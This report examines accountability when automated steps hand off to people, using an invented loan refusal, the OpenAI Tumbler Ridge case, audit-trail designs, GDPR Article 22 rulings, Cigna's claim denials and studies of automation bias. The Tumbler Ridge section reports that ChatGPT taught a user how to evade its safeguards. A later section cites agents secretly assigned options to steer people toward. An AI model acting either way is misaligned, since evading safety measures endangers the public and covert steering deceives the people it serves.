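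The result has limits even for hospitals. The trial had no control group of hospitals working without the method during the same months, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals introduced the five elements together with workshops, role play, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to change habits, so the trial cannot show which part reduced errors.

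Even so, the last element would have exposed the mistake in the loan. A handler who had to type the income from the payslip would have entered 3,100, and the software could have compared that with the extracted figure of 1,300. The software would need to hide the extracted figure until the handler had typed the income, or a hurried handler would copy it.

The rest of I-PASS is harder to transfer to machines. A doctor who feels uneasy about a patient can mention it, but the language model returned 1,300 without any sign of doubt. The doctor taking over can also ask the one going home what a note means, whereas a handler can learn nothing from the bank's rule beyond its threshold. The hospitals also trained doctors in both giving and receiving handoffs. A bank that redesigns its note to handlers but leaves them 40 seconds per case has copied the format and left out most of what Starmer and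 colleagues tested. I-PASS is a good source of ideas for handoffs from machines, but its 23% reduction in errors is little guide to how many errors those ideas would prevent there.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at the family home and six people at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can partly reconstruct how an automated flag led to human decisions.

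O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and the case then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether OpenAI should inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

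Exactly what the system flagged is less clear. OpenAI described the category as "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). A lawsuit from the family of an injured 12-year-old calls it "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Sharma (2026), speaks of "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with the company's assessment. A journalist made some of the conversations public in September 2026. The journalist learned that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

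The main dispute is over who decided not to call the police. About a dozen employees debated whether to call and decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The victims' lawyers say that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's leaders overruled the team.

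Thirty further lawsuits, filed in September 2026, allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overrode the recommendation and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision. No court has tested these allegations.

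The two versions describe different failures. If the plaintiffs are right, the information reached people who understood it, but the power to act on it belonged to others with different concerns. If OpenAI is right, the same people had both the information and the power to act, and the fault, if there was one, was in the threshold. A log that showed only "flagged, reviewed, banned" would fit both versions. Telling them apart would require a record of what the investigators recommended, who made the final decision, and the reason that person gave at the time.

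The RCMP confirmed to Associated Press that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting. The police already knew the shooter from earlier mental health calls, but they didn't have the conversations OpenAI held, so neither could combine the two. Nobody can know whether combining this information would have been enough to prevent the attack, though British Columbia claims in its own lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented it.

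The ban did not pass the problem to anyone either. The banned user opened a second account, so OpenAI was still dealing with the same person. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

Even after the shooting, OpenAI reached the RCMP through the provincial government. On 11 February, a provincial official met OpenAI representatives about a possible Canadian office, at a meeting planned weeks before. Premier David Eby says in CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented ‘horrific’ Tumbler Ridge* that the meeting took place a couple of hours after police named the shooter. According to a provincial statement reported by Global News, OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it might have evidence.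 The next day it asked the province how to reach the RCMP, and an official put the two in touch. The OpenAI employees at the meeting may not have known about the shooter's account. The request suggests that the company had no ready contact at the RCMP, so a decision to refer the case in June 2025 might also have met a practical obstacle.

Eby later gave the company some credit, saying it "did come forward" and had not tried to cover anything up, but he called its silence before the killings a "colossal, horrific mistake" (The Canadian Press, *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). In April Altman apologised to the town for not having alerted the police.

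OpenAI has since changed several steps of the chain. O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. The criteria for informing the police are now more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI concedes in the letter that, under these criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found it today.

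Part of this change seems to predate the shooting. In late February, O'Leary wrote that work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force by 10 February, nobody had applied them to the account banned in June. Companies that change a threshold usually apply it only to new cases. Rechecking old cases requires a record of what the reviewers saw and which criteria they used, and someone assigned to do the rechecking.

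OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the newer version of the chain. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the case, send it on for closer review or ban the user. A small number of serious cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk, and OpenAI informs the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The document does not state who makes the final decision on a referral, which is the point in dispute for June 2025.

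Canadian politicians want companies to have less control over that decision. Eby has asked for a national threshold for reporting to the police, and British Columbia's attorney general has asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

The evidence remains hard to obtain. In February, police were seeking orders to preserve any material held by AI companies (Eby, 2026). OpenAI refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The company has also asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. The attorney general replies that the decision not to report the account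 was made in the United States. OpenAI's own records are probably the most useful for establishing who made that decision.

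## Recording the human steps

A technical trace usually stops where a person takes over. People pass work on by email, phone or typing a ticket into another company's system, and the trace identifier doesn't go with it unless somebody adds it. In the loan case, the trace therefore misses the refusal, the step the applicant will complain about.

### A case number that outlives the request

The bank can link the parts with an ordinary case number. Suppose it assigns LN-48213 when the applicant presses "submit" and puts that number on every later record. Unlike a trace identifier, the case number lasts until the bank has dealt with the final complaint. Uploading a second payslip or rerunning the score creates a new trace under the same case number.

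| Record | Its own identifier | Where the case number goes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine steps | Trace `7c1e09d4…` | The bank's stored file for the application |
| Contractor's ticket | Ticket 90517 | A field that the bank's software fills in |
| Email asking for a clearer payslip | The message's identifier | The subject line |
| Phone call from the applicant | Often none | A note that the employee writes afterwards |
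| Second payslip | A new trace | The same stored file |

The case number is reliable only if people copy it correctly. An employee who mistypes it as LN-48231 attaches the email to somebody else's loan, and neither file shows an error. Bank account numbers include check digits, which a computer calculates from the other digits, so most typing mistakes produce an invalid number. Case numbers can include them too.

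Phone calls are harder to document, because the only record may be what somebody remembers. A note of the call should therefore give the time it was written as well as the time of the call. A note written in the same minute is better evidence than one an employee added after a complaint arrived.

### Process mining and the handover of work

Once the records share a case number, *process mining* can combine them. This is a set of methods for reconstructing how an organisation works from the logs its office software already keeps. In *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs* (2005), van der Aalst, Reijers and Song need only four facts about each event: its case, activity, performer and place in the order of events. They tried their methods on a log from a Dutch public works department with about 1,000 employees.

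The following invented log covers the loan from the first machine step to the letter.

| Case | Activity | Completed | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-48213 | Extract payslip figures | Monday 14:02:13.480 | Language model |
| LN-48213 | Score application | Monday 14:02:13.690 | Scoring program |
| LN-48213 | Refer to a person | Monday 14:02:13.710 | Bank's software |
| LN-48213 | Decline application | Tuesday 09:30:20 | Handler 17 |
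| LN-48213 | Send refusal letter | Tuesday 09:31:05 | Bank's software |

Van der Aalst and colleagues say that work passes from one performer to another when the second completes the next activity in the same case. Their basic *handover of work* measure compares how often this happens with how often it could have happened:

```
                     times q directly follows p within a case
handover(p, q)  =  --------------------------------------------
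                    sum over all cases of (number of steps - 1)
```

The loan has five steps, so work could change hands at four places. The handler directly follows the bank's software once, which gives 1/4, or 0.25. In the original article's example, five cases with 19 events have 14 such places. John hands work to Mike twice, which gives 2/14, or about 0.14.

A related measure, *subcontracting*, counts how often one performer acts between two steps by another. Here, the bank's software carried out the referral and the letter, and the handler, who works for a contractor, made the refusal between them. The pattern occurs once, and a five-step case has three places where it could occur, so the result is 1/3.

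The language model never comes directly before the handler, so its basic handover score is zero. A variant also counts indirect succession, multiplying the score by a factor, say 0.5, for every step in between. Two steps lie between the model and the handler, which gives 0.25. The divisor, weighted in the same way, is 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 6.125, so the model's score is about 0.04. The scoring program gets 0.08 and the bank's software 0.16. The model therefore has the weakest link to the handler who made the refusal, even though it caused that refusal. These measures describe how work moves between steps and do not show who influenced the outcome.

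They also depend on a complete log. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that events may be missing if people work by hand or if another organisation's system handles the step. Without the contractor's row, the bank's software appears to hand the case to itself, with a score of 1/3, and the refusal looks fully automatic apart from an unexplained overnight pause.

Even a complete log can suggest a link that does not exist. According to the article, a hospital log may show a blood sample just before a patient's death, though the sample did not cause it. The measures are of little use for a single case, but over thousands of cases they might show that two handlers receive most of the referrals or that no handler ever sends a case back to the bank.

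The log above also records only when each step ended, so it cannot separate the long wait from the 40-second review. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (Padella, Vinci and de Leoni, 2025) uses a fuller definition of an event that includes a stage, such as "schedule", "start" or "complete". With a "start" row for the handler at 09:29:40, the log would show both periods.

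### The loan as a provenance graph

Process mining shows the order in which people and programs acted, but not what each one used. For that, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) offers a standard model of provenance, the history of how something came to exist. The model has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a payslip or a score. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent*, in Dublin Core's summary of the model, is responsible for an activity or for the existence of an entity.

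In a slightly simplified form of the model's notation, the loan looks like this:

```
used(extraction, payslip)
wasGeneratedBy(income_1300, extraction)
used(scoring, income_1300)
wasGeneratedBy(score_0.31, scoring)
used(referral, score_0.31)
wasGeneratedBy(note_recommend_decline, referral)
used(review, note_recommend_decline)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, review)

wasAssociatedWith(review, handler_17, review_procedure)
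actedOnBehalfOf(handler_17, contractor, review)
actedOnBehalfOf(contractor, bank, review)
```

An investigator can start from the refusal and follow the first eight lines upwards to the payslip. The most informative detail is the absence of `used(review, payslip)`. According to this record, the review used only the note.

The ninth line names the handler and the procedure the handler was supposed to follow, which W3C's *Prov Mappings* calls a plan. Naming the plan is optional but useful here, because if the contractor's procedure requires handlers to open the payslip, the record contains both the instruction and the sign that the handler did not follow it.

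The last two lines record delegation, which PROV defines as giving an agent the authority and responsibility to carry out an activity, while the party it acts for "retains some responsibility" for the outcome. In an example that LinkML's *Class: Delegation* reproduces, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV doesn't specify to what degree.

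Each line is also a claim by whoever wrote it. The bank might record the contractor as acting on its behalf, while the contractor records itself as an independent service. Settling the disagreement requires checking the contract, because the graph only records each party's claim.

### Delegated authority in access tokens

A company usually writes a provenance graph after the work is done, but access tokens can record delegation as it happens. An *access token* is a small piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents to another system to show what it is allowed to do. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, describes how to exchange one token for another and defines a field called `act`, for "actor".

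Suppose the handler presses "decline" and the contractor's ticketing software reports this to the bank. Its token could contain:

```
{
  "sub": "handler-17",
  "act": { "sub": "ticketing-software" }
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person whose authority the software is using, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the software. The bank can log both. If the ticketing software signed in with one account for the whole contractor, the bank's log would record every refusal under the contractor's name, without identifying the handler.

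An `act` field can contain another `act` field, so a token can list a chain of programs, with the current one outermost. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding on access. The earlier actors are included only for information, which is what an investigator needs from them.

Chains of this kind are becoming more common as AI agents give tasks to other agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) treats each delegation as a possible gap in accountability, because agents pass on instructions and credentials through chains that companies rarely verify. The paper describes one remedy, ARIA, a model that records every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can check.

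A token shows that the software had the handler's authority, but not that the handler read anything or even pressed the button. It also doesn't describe the loan. *HGC* (2026), a proposal for companies that switch between AI providers, argues that a record should tie each approval to the exact action, so that the approval doesn't carry over if the action changes. If a handler approves 12,000 euros and somebody then raises the amount to 15,000, the first approval should no longer count. Tokens often expire within hours, so the bank has to copy their contents into the case file to keep them.

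### What a record of a human step should contain

The methods so far identify the handler and show where the refusal falls in the sequence of events. A complaint also requires evidence of what the handler could see and do. The table gives one possible record for the loan, with details invented where the case does not specify them.

| Field | Entry for the loan |
|---|---|
| Case and trace | LN-48213; `7c1e09d4…` |
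| Handler and role | Handler 17, first reviewer, employed by the contractor |
| Shown | Score of 0.31; note "recommend decline"; link to the payslip, not opened |
| Options | Approve, decline, ask the bank for information, pass to a senior reviewer |
| Authority | May approve loans of up to 15,000 euros |
| Time | Opened 09:29:40, closed 09:30:20 |
| Action | Declined |
| Reason | "Score above limit" |
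| Override | None |
| Unresolved | None |

Companies are most likely to get the "shown" field wrong. The record should distinguish between what was on the screen, what the handler could have opened and what the handler did open, not just list the payslip among the case documents. The bank could save a picture of every screen, or it could save the version of the page layout and the data that filled it, which take less space and are easier to search.

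The recorded options have to be the ones the software allowed at that moment. If it blocked approval for scores above 0.25, "approve" should not appear for those scores, even if the handler's contract allowed it. Handlers should also be able to decline to decide. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft from the company Brightbeam AI, calls for software to distinguish a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence, a timeout or a failure. Otherwise a handler who had doubts looks the same in the log as one who was away.

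The time field measures how long the case was open, not how much attention the reviewer gave it. It is still useful at the extremes, since nobody can compare a payslip with a database in two seconds. But this record doesn't contain enough evidence to show whether a 40-second review was genuine.

Handlers should enter the reason before the case closes, because a reason written after a complaint may be meant to defend the decision. A sentence in the handler's own words is more informative than a menu choice, though a tired handler will soon paste the same sentence into every case. Even an entry as short as "score above limit" is useful, because it shows that the handler gave the machine's result as the reason and added nothing.

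An override occurs when a person departs from what the machine proposed. Shahid and colleagues would record it as an event with the exact change, the reason and a fingerprint of the content. They complain that such corrections now get lost in chat threads and ticket comments. If the handler had opened the payslip, the record would show the income changed from 1,300 to 3,100, the reason "payslip says 3,100", a new score of 0.08 and an approval. If the bank grouped a few dozen such records by model version, it would learn that the model misreads incomes, a problem it had not found through tracing.

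The last field is for open questions. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) includes unresolved items in its handoff record, along with the evidence, the decisions so far and the obligations that pass to the receiver. It also requires the receiver to check the evidence again before relying on an earlier decision. That rule would bar a handler from treating "recommend decline" as settled, though one might still do so in practice.

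### Three proposals from 2026, and what has been tested

Three recent proposals cover different parts of such a record. The broadest is the audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues, which follows a language model from the choice of training data to its use. The first of its three layers captures events from software and people, the second stores them so that later changes are detectable, and the third lets auditors search and check them.

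Employees record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, such as a statement that an evaluation is complete. A small command-line program prompts them for the responsible person, the reason, the scope and any conditions. These records would cover the bank's choice of the 0.25 threshold.

The trail is weaker on individual cases. Its shared fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment but not the case, so the bank would have to put the case number, LN-48213, among the free-form details. The signed pointer is more useful for the loan. The contractor could give the bank a signed reference to an entry in its own log, plus a few harmless fields, and withhold the full entry until a dispute requires it.

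Ojewale and colleagues built a working Python library and describe its overhead as modest but report no measurements. They show how the trail would help in two invented incidents, one at a bank and one in a health system. They leave it to future research to study how developers, auditors and regulators would use it.

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, come closer to the handler's desk. Their September review of AI in recruitment ends with a handoff contract, a set of rules for passing a case from software to a person. It has five parts:

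- The *trigger* says when a person must step in, for example because evidence is missing, sources conflict or an action is irreversible.
- The *evidence bundle* contains the request, the filters, the source for each claim, the uncertainty, the model and prompt versions, and the exact action proposed.
- *Authority* means a competent reviewer who can ask for information, override the proposal or stop the process.
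- The *execution boundary* keeps a recommendation separate from acting on it, so that sending a rejection needs its own authorisation and its own log entry.
- *Contest and learning* covers the reason for any override and a way for the candidate to object.

Software would store all this as one versioned record. For the loan, the second part would have put the income next to its source, and the third would have let the handler act on it. Zhao and Wei say that nobody has validated the contract. They propose comparing it with ordinary review, with equal time for reviewers, and measuring the quality of decisions and corrections, delays, appeals, and how readily people defer to the machine. Equal time matters because the record takes longer to read than a score. If its readers were given extra time, researchers could not tell whether the contract or the extra time had helped.

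*Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) describes a similar contract, also only a design, for software that teachers build with AI. It adds a field for what each decision makes available or unavailable later in the chain, which the other proposals would benefit from including.

The third proposal, by Mohinta and Cardona (2026), in *Spatial Action Review*, comes from electron microscopy. Given part of an image, a model answers a question about the mitochondria in it (small structures inside cells) and separately marks where they are. A scientist tends to read the answer, while the next program uses the marks. The dashboard shows both, and a supervisor chooses one of four outcomes: accept the marks, pass the image to an expert, hold it for a stricter check, or flag the model for revision. The dashboard logs the choice with the state of the case and the threshold in force.

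Mohinta and Cardona tested the model's outputs on 541 image regions. The model answered correctly in 272, but in 54.4% of those its marks covered fewer than half of the mitochondria. A supervisor who read only the answers would have accepted them in all of those cases. On a separate set of 753 regions, none of five versions of a related model gave answers that were a good guide to its marks.

The log should include the threshold, because changing it changes which cases pass. In the same data, the failure rate among correct answers rose to 75.4% when the researchers required the marks to cover 70% of the mitochondria instead of half. A supervisor may have accepted a case that passed on Monday but would fail under Tuesday's stricter threshold, and that decision will look careless if the log doesn't include Monday's threshold.

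| Proposal | Human act it records | Built | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Approvals, waivers and statements about a system | Yes, as a small library | No measured overhead, no study with users |
| Zhao and Wei | A reviewer's decision on one case, with evidence and reason | No | No |
| Mohinta and Cardona | One of four outcomes for one image region | Yes, as a dashboard | On model outputs, not on reviewers |

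Mohinta and Cardona's test is a good argument for showing supervisors both outputs, but it does not show that supervisors make better decisions when they use the dashboard. The paper leaves effects on reviewers to later work. Similarly, two versions of CHAP's software, written in different programming languages, pass the same technical tests, which shows that they can exchange records but not that the records help anyone. A bank that adopts any of these designs today is relying on its own judgement that they will work.

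### Records of handlers as surveillance

A log of every case a handler opened, with the seconds spent on it and the result, is also a record of the handler's work. Van der Aalst and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a company can use such logs to measure each employee's performance. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails should not legitimise the surveillance of workers. This objection is serious because the fields that help a refused applicant are often the ones a manager would use to make handlers work faster.

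In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these records because they concern an identifiable handler as well as an applicant. The employer needs a lawful ground for keeping them, which can rarely be consent, because few employees can freely refuse. It must tell handlers what it records and why, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete the records when the purpose ends. Before monitoring staff systematically, it will usually also have to assess the risks in writing. In the loan case, both companies must meet these duties if the contractor collects the records and the bank receives them for its own purposes.

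National labour law can add further requirements. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the contractor's handlers work there, the bank can't obtain the time field just by requiring it in the contract. The European Court of Human Rights set a general standard in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that had read an employee's messages. Courts have to consider whether the employee had notice, how far the monitoring went, what reason the employer had and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

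Records of human handlers can still be personal data after the names are removed. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggested hiding identities so that data protection law would not apply, and this can be enough for studying how work flows. But "Handler 17" is still personal data for a contractor that keeps the list matching numbers to names, and a shift plan may identify the person even without that list. A complaint also sometimes requires the real name, so the record can't be fully anonymous from the start.

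The bank and the contractor can still limit the intrusion:

- The bank's file contains only the handler's number. The contractor keeps the list of names separately and opens it for a particular complaint.
- The software records what happens inside a case and nothing between cases, so it captures neither breaks nor private messages.
- Managers see figures for teams, and an agreement with staff rules out using the case records for pay or discipline except in defined cases such as fraud.
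- Every look at a handler's records is itself logged, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend for exports from an audit trail.
- The link between number and name disappears when the period for complaints ends.

Limiting how the records are used also makes them more accurate. A handler who expects a penalty for quick decisions can leave a case open while doing something else, and one who expects a penalty for slow decisions will close it early. Either way, the time field no longer measures the review.

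The records can also protect handlers if they cover working conditions. A reader would judge the 40-second refusal differently if the file also showed that the contractor expected 60 cases an hour, that the payslip opened in a separate program, and that approvals needed a second signature while refusals did not. Managers set those conditions, and recording them does not intrude on anyone's privacy.

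## Which step is the decision, and whether human review was real

Three steps in the loan case could count as the decision to refuse: the score of 0.31, the bank's rule that turned the score into "recommend decline", and the handler's click. Which one counts matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 does not apply if the decision was the click, since a person made it, but it may apply if the decision was the score, which involved no person.

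The scoring supplier can easily answer that it only delivers a number and the bank decides, and the bank can just as easily answer that a human looked at the case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what it held about her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

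The judges rejected that last argument in five steps:

1. Article 22 applies if three conditions hold together. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that the term may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The term is therefore broad enough to cover calculating the probability that somebody will repay.
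3. SCHUFA's calculation is automated, which nobody disputed.
4. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affects the applicant significantly, although the bank issues the refusal.
5. It follows that if the bank "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

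The judges supported this reading by considering what would follow if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision. The agency would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, because it would have decided nothing. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it does not know how the agency calculates the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them.

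A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The supplier in the loan case only partly resembles SCHUFA, which collects its own data and is responsible for how it uses them. If the supplier only runs a program on figures the bank sends, following the bank's instructions, the bank is probably responsible for both the score and the refusal. The applicant would then have one company to pursue instead of two, and the dispute would be about the handler's role in the decision.

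### Objections, and how courts have applied the ruling

Step 2 is open to challenge. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, pointed out that a score may not be a decision at all, and that the judges relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. Another bank with a different threshold might approve the same applicant at the same score of 0.31.

This makes the legal status of a calculation depend on what someone else later does with it. A supplier using the same software for 50 client banks could be making automated decisions for 30 of them and supplying advice to the other 20. That is awkward for the supplier, but the alternative seems worse because the applicant would have no one to ask. A supplier can also require its clients to report how they use the score.

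The judges did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and German courts soon disagreed about how to prove it. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a business relies on the scores it pays for unless the agency shows otherwise. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Leipzig regional court went further and found an abstract risk of such influence sufficient.

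Higher regional courts wanted evidence about the individual refusal. The Munich court (OLG München, 2025) required claimants to show that a contract partner's decision in their own case rested at least largely on the score. According to PayTechLaw, these courts also noted that lending law requires banks to consider income, collateral and assets. But a bank can have a legal duty to consider income and still fail to do so, as in the loan case, where nobody opened the payslip.

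Germany's Federal Court of Justice settled much of this on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. Claimants still have to prove the link between score and refusal, but courts will presume that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a company and an unfavourable decision followed promptly, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule and welcomes it, because a refused customer cannot see a bank's internal files, but objects that people can demand details of the calculation only after it has harmed them. SCHUFA still won the appeals, and the four cases went back to the lower court.

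The presumption makes timestamps evidence. In the loan case, 19 hours passed between the score and the refusal, which a court might well consider prompt. The note "recommend decline" and the handler's stated reason, "score above limit", are better evidence, and both are in the bank's file. A credit agency that wants to rebut the presumption needs the lender's records of what else the lender considered, so it has reason to ask for them in the contract.

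Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on both companies in such a chain. An energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. It held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made one automated decision by producing the score and the supplier had made another by screening the application. The supplier's decision was permissible because it was necessary for a contract, though the authority reprimanded the supplier for providing poor information. KSV1870 had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent, so it may no longer score that customer for automated decisions unless the customer agrees.

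A chain can therefore contain more than one decision, each with its own legal basis. For the loan, the score probably counts as a decision if handlers nearly always follow it. The bank could check its own log to see how often they do. Suppose handlers declined 985 of the last 1,000 applications that the rule referred to them. That looks like the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment. But the score may also be good, and the handlers may have agreed with it after a proper review, so the quality of the review matters.

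### Legal tests for human involvement

The main European guidance comes from the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. The review has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The company should also record in its written risk assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

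California's test is more explicit. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output without human involvement, and a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer meets all three conditions in the regulations. Lending decisions are covered, although California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

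| Question | European guidelines | California's rules | The 40-second refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the reviewer change the outcome? | Authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of their own analysis | Yes on paper: the handler could approve up to 15,000 euros |
| Did the reviewer understand the output? | Competence to change the decision | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Doubtful: "score above limit" treats 0.25 as a limit on approvals, when the bank set it as a trigger for review |
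| Did the reviewer examine other evidence? | Consideration of all the relevant data | Review and analysis of the output and other relevant information | No: the handler did not open the payslip |

The refusal fails both tests on the last row, and would fail even if the handler had spent ten minutes on it. Neither test sets a minimum time. An experienced handler could open the payslip, notice the 3,100 and correct the income within 40 seconds, and that would probably count as real involvement.

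The company may have to prove that a human was really involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review was much more than a symbolic act. A bank that can only produce the handler's name and the word "declined" would be in a similar position.

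### The Cigna records

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, a large US health insurer, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to company doctors for denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at a time took ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files.

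The doctors formally met both legal tests' requirements for a reviewer, since they were qualified and could have approved a claim. But they apparently did not look at any evidence. The documents show this far more clearly than in the loan case, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. That figure is an average, however, and if doctors submitted claims in batches, no single claim took 1.2 seconds. The average therefore only suggests that they did not look at the evidence, whereas a log of each batch and the files opened before it would have shown this directly.

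Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology that used no AI and sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That timing matters for patients' health, but it does not address the allegation about the doctors, and patients could still receive the bill for claims Cigna denied.

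Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let other claims proceed, but the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

### How often reviewers catch wrong advice

A reviewer who opens the file may still follow the machine's advice. Researchers call this *automation bias*, and they can measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

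Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The study was small and used written cases, but its result still counts against the idea that training alone makes people good reviewers.

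Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%.

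The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers catch errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a handler can decline a loan with one click but needs a second signature to approve it, the software similarly makes it harder to disagree with a recommendation to decline.

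Reviewers may do even worse when the system favours a particular option. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

Human review did help in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for each family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault fed the program some wrong inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers compared these with the scores the program should have shown and found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

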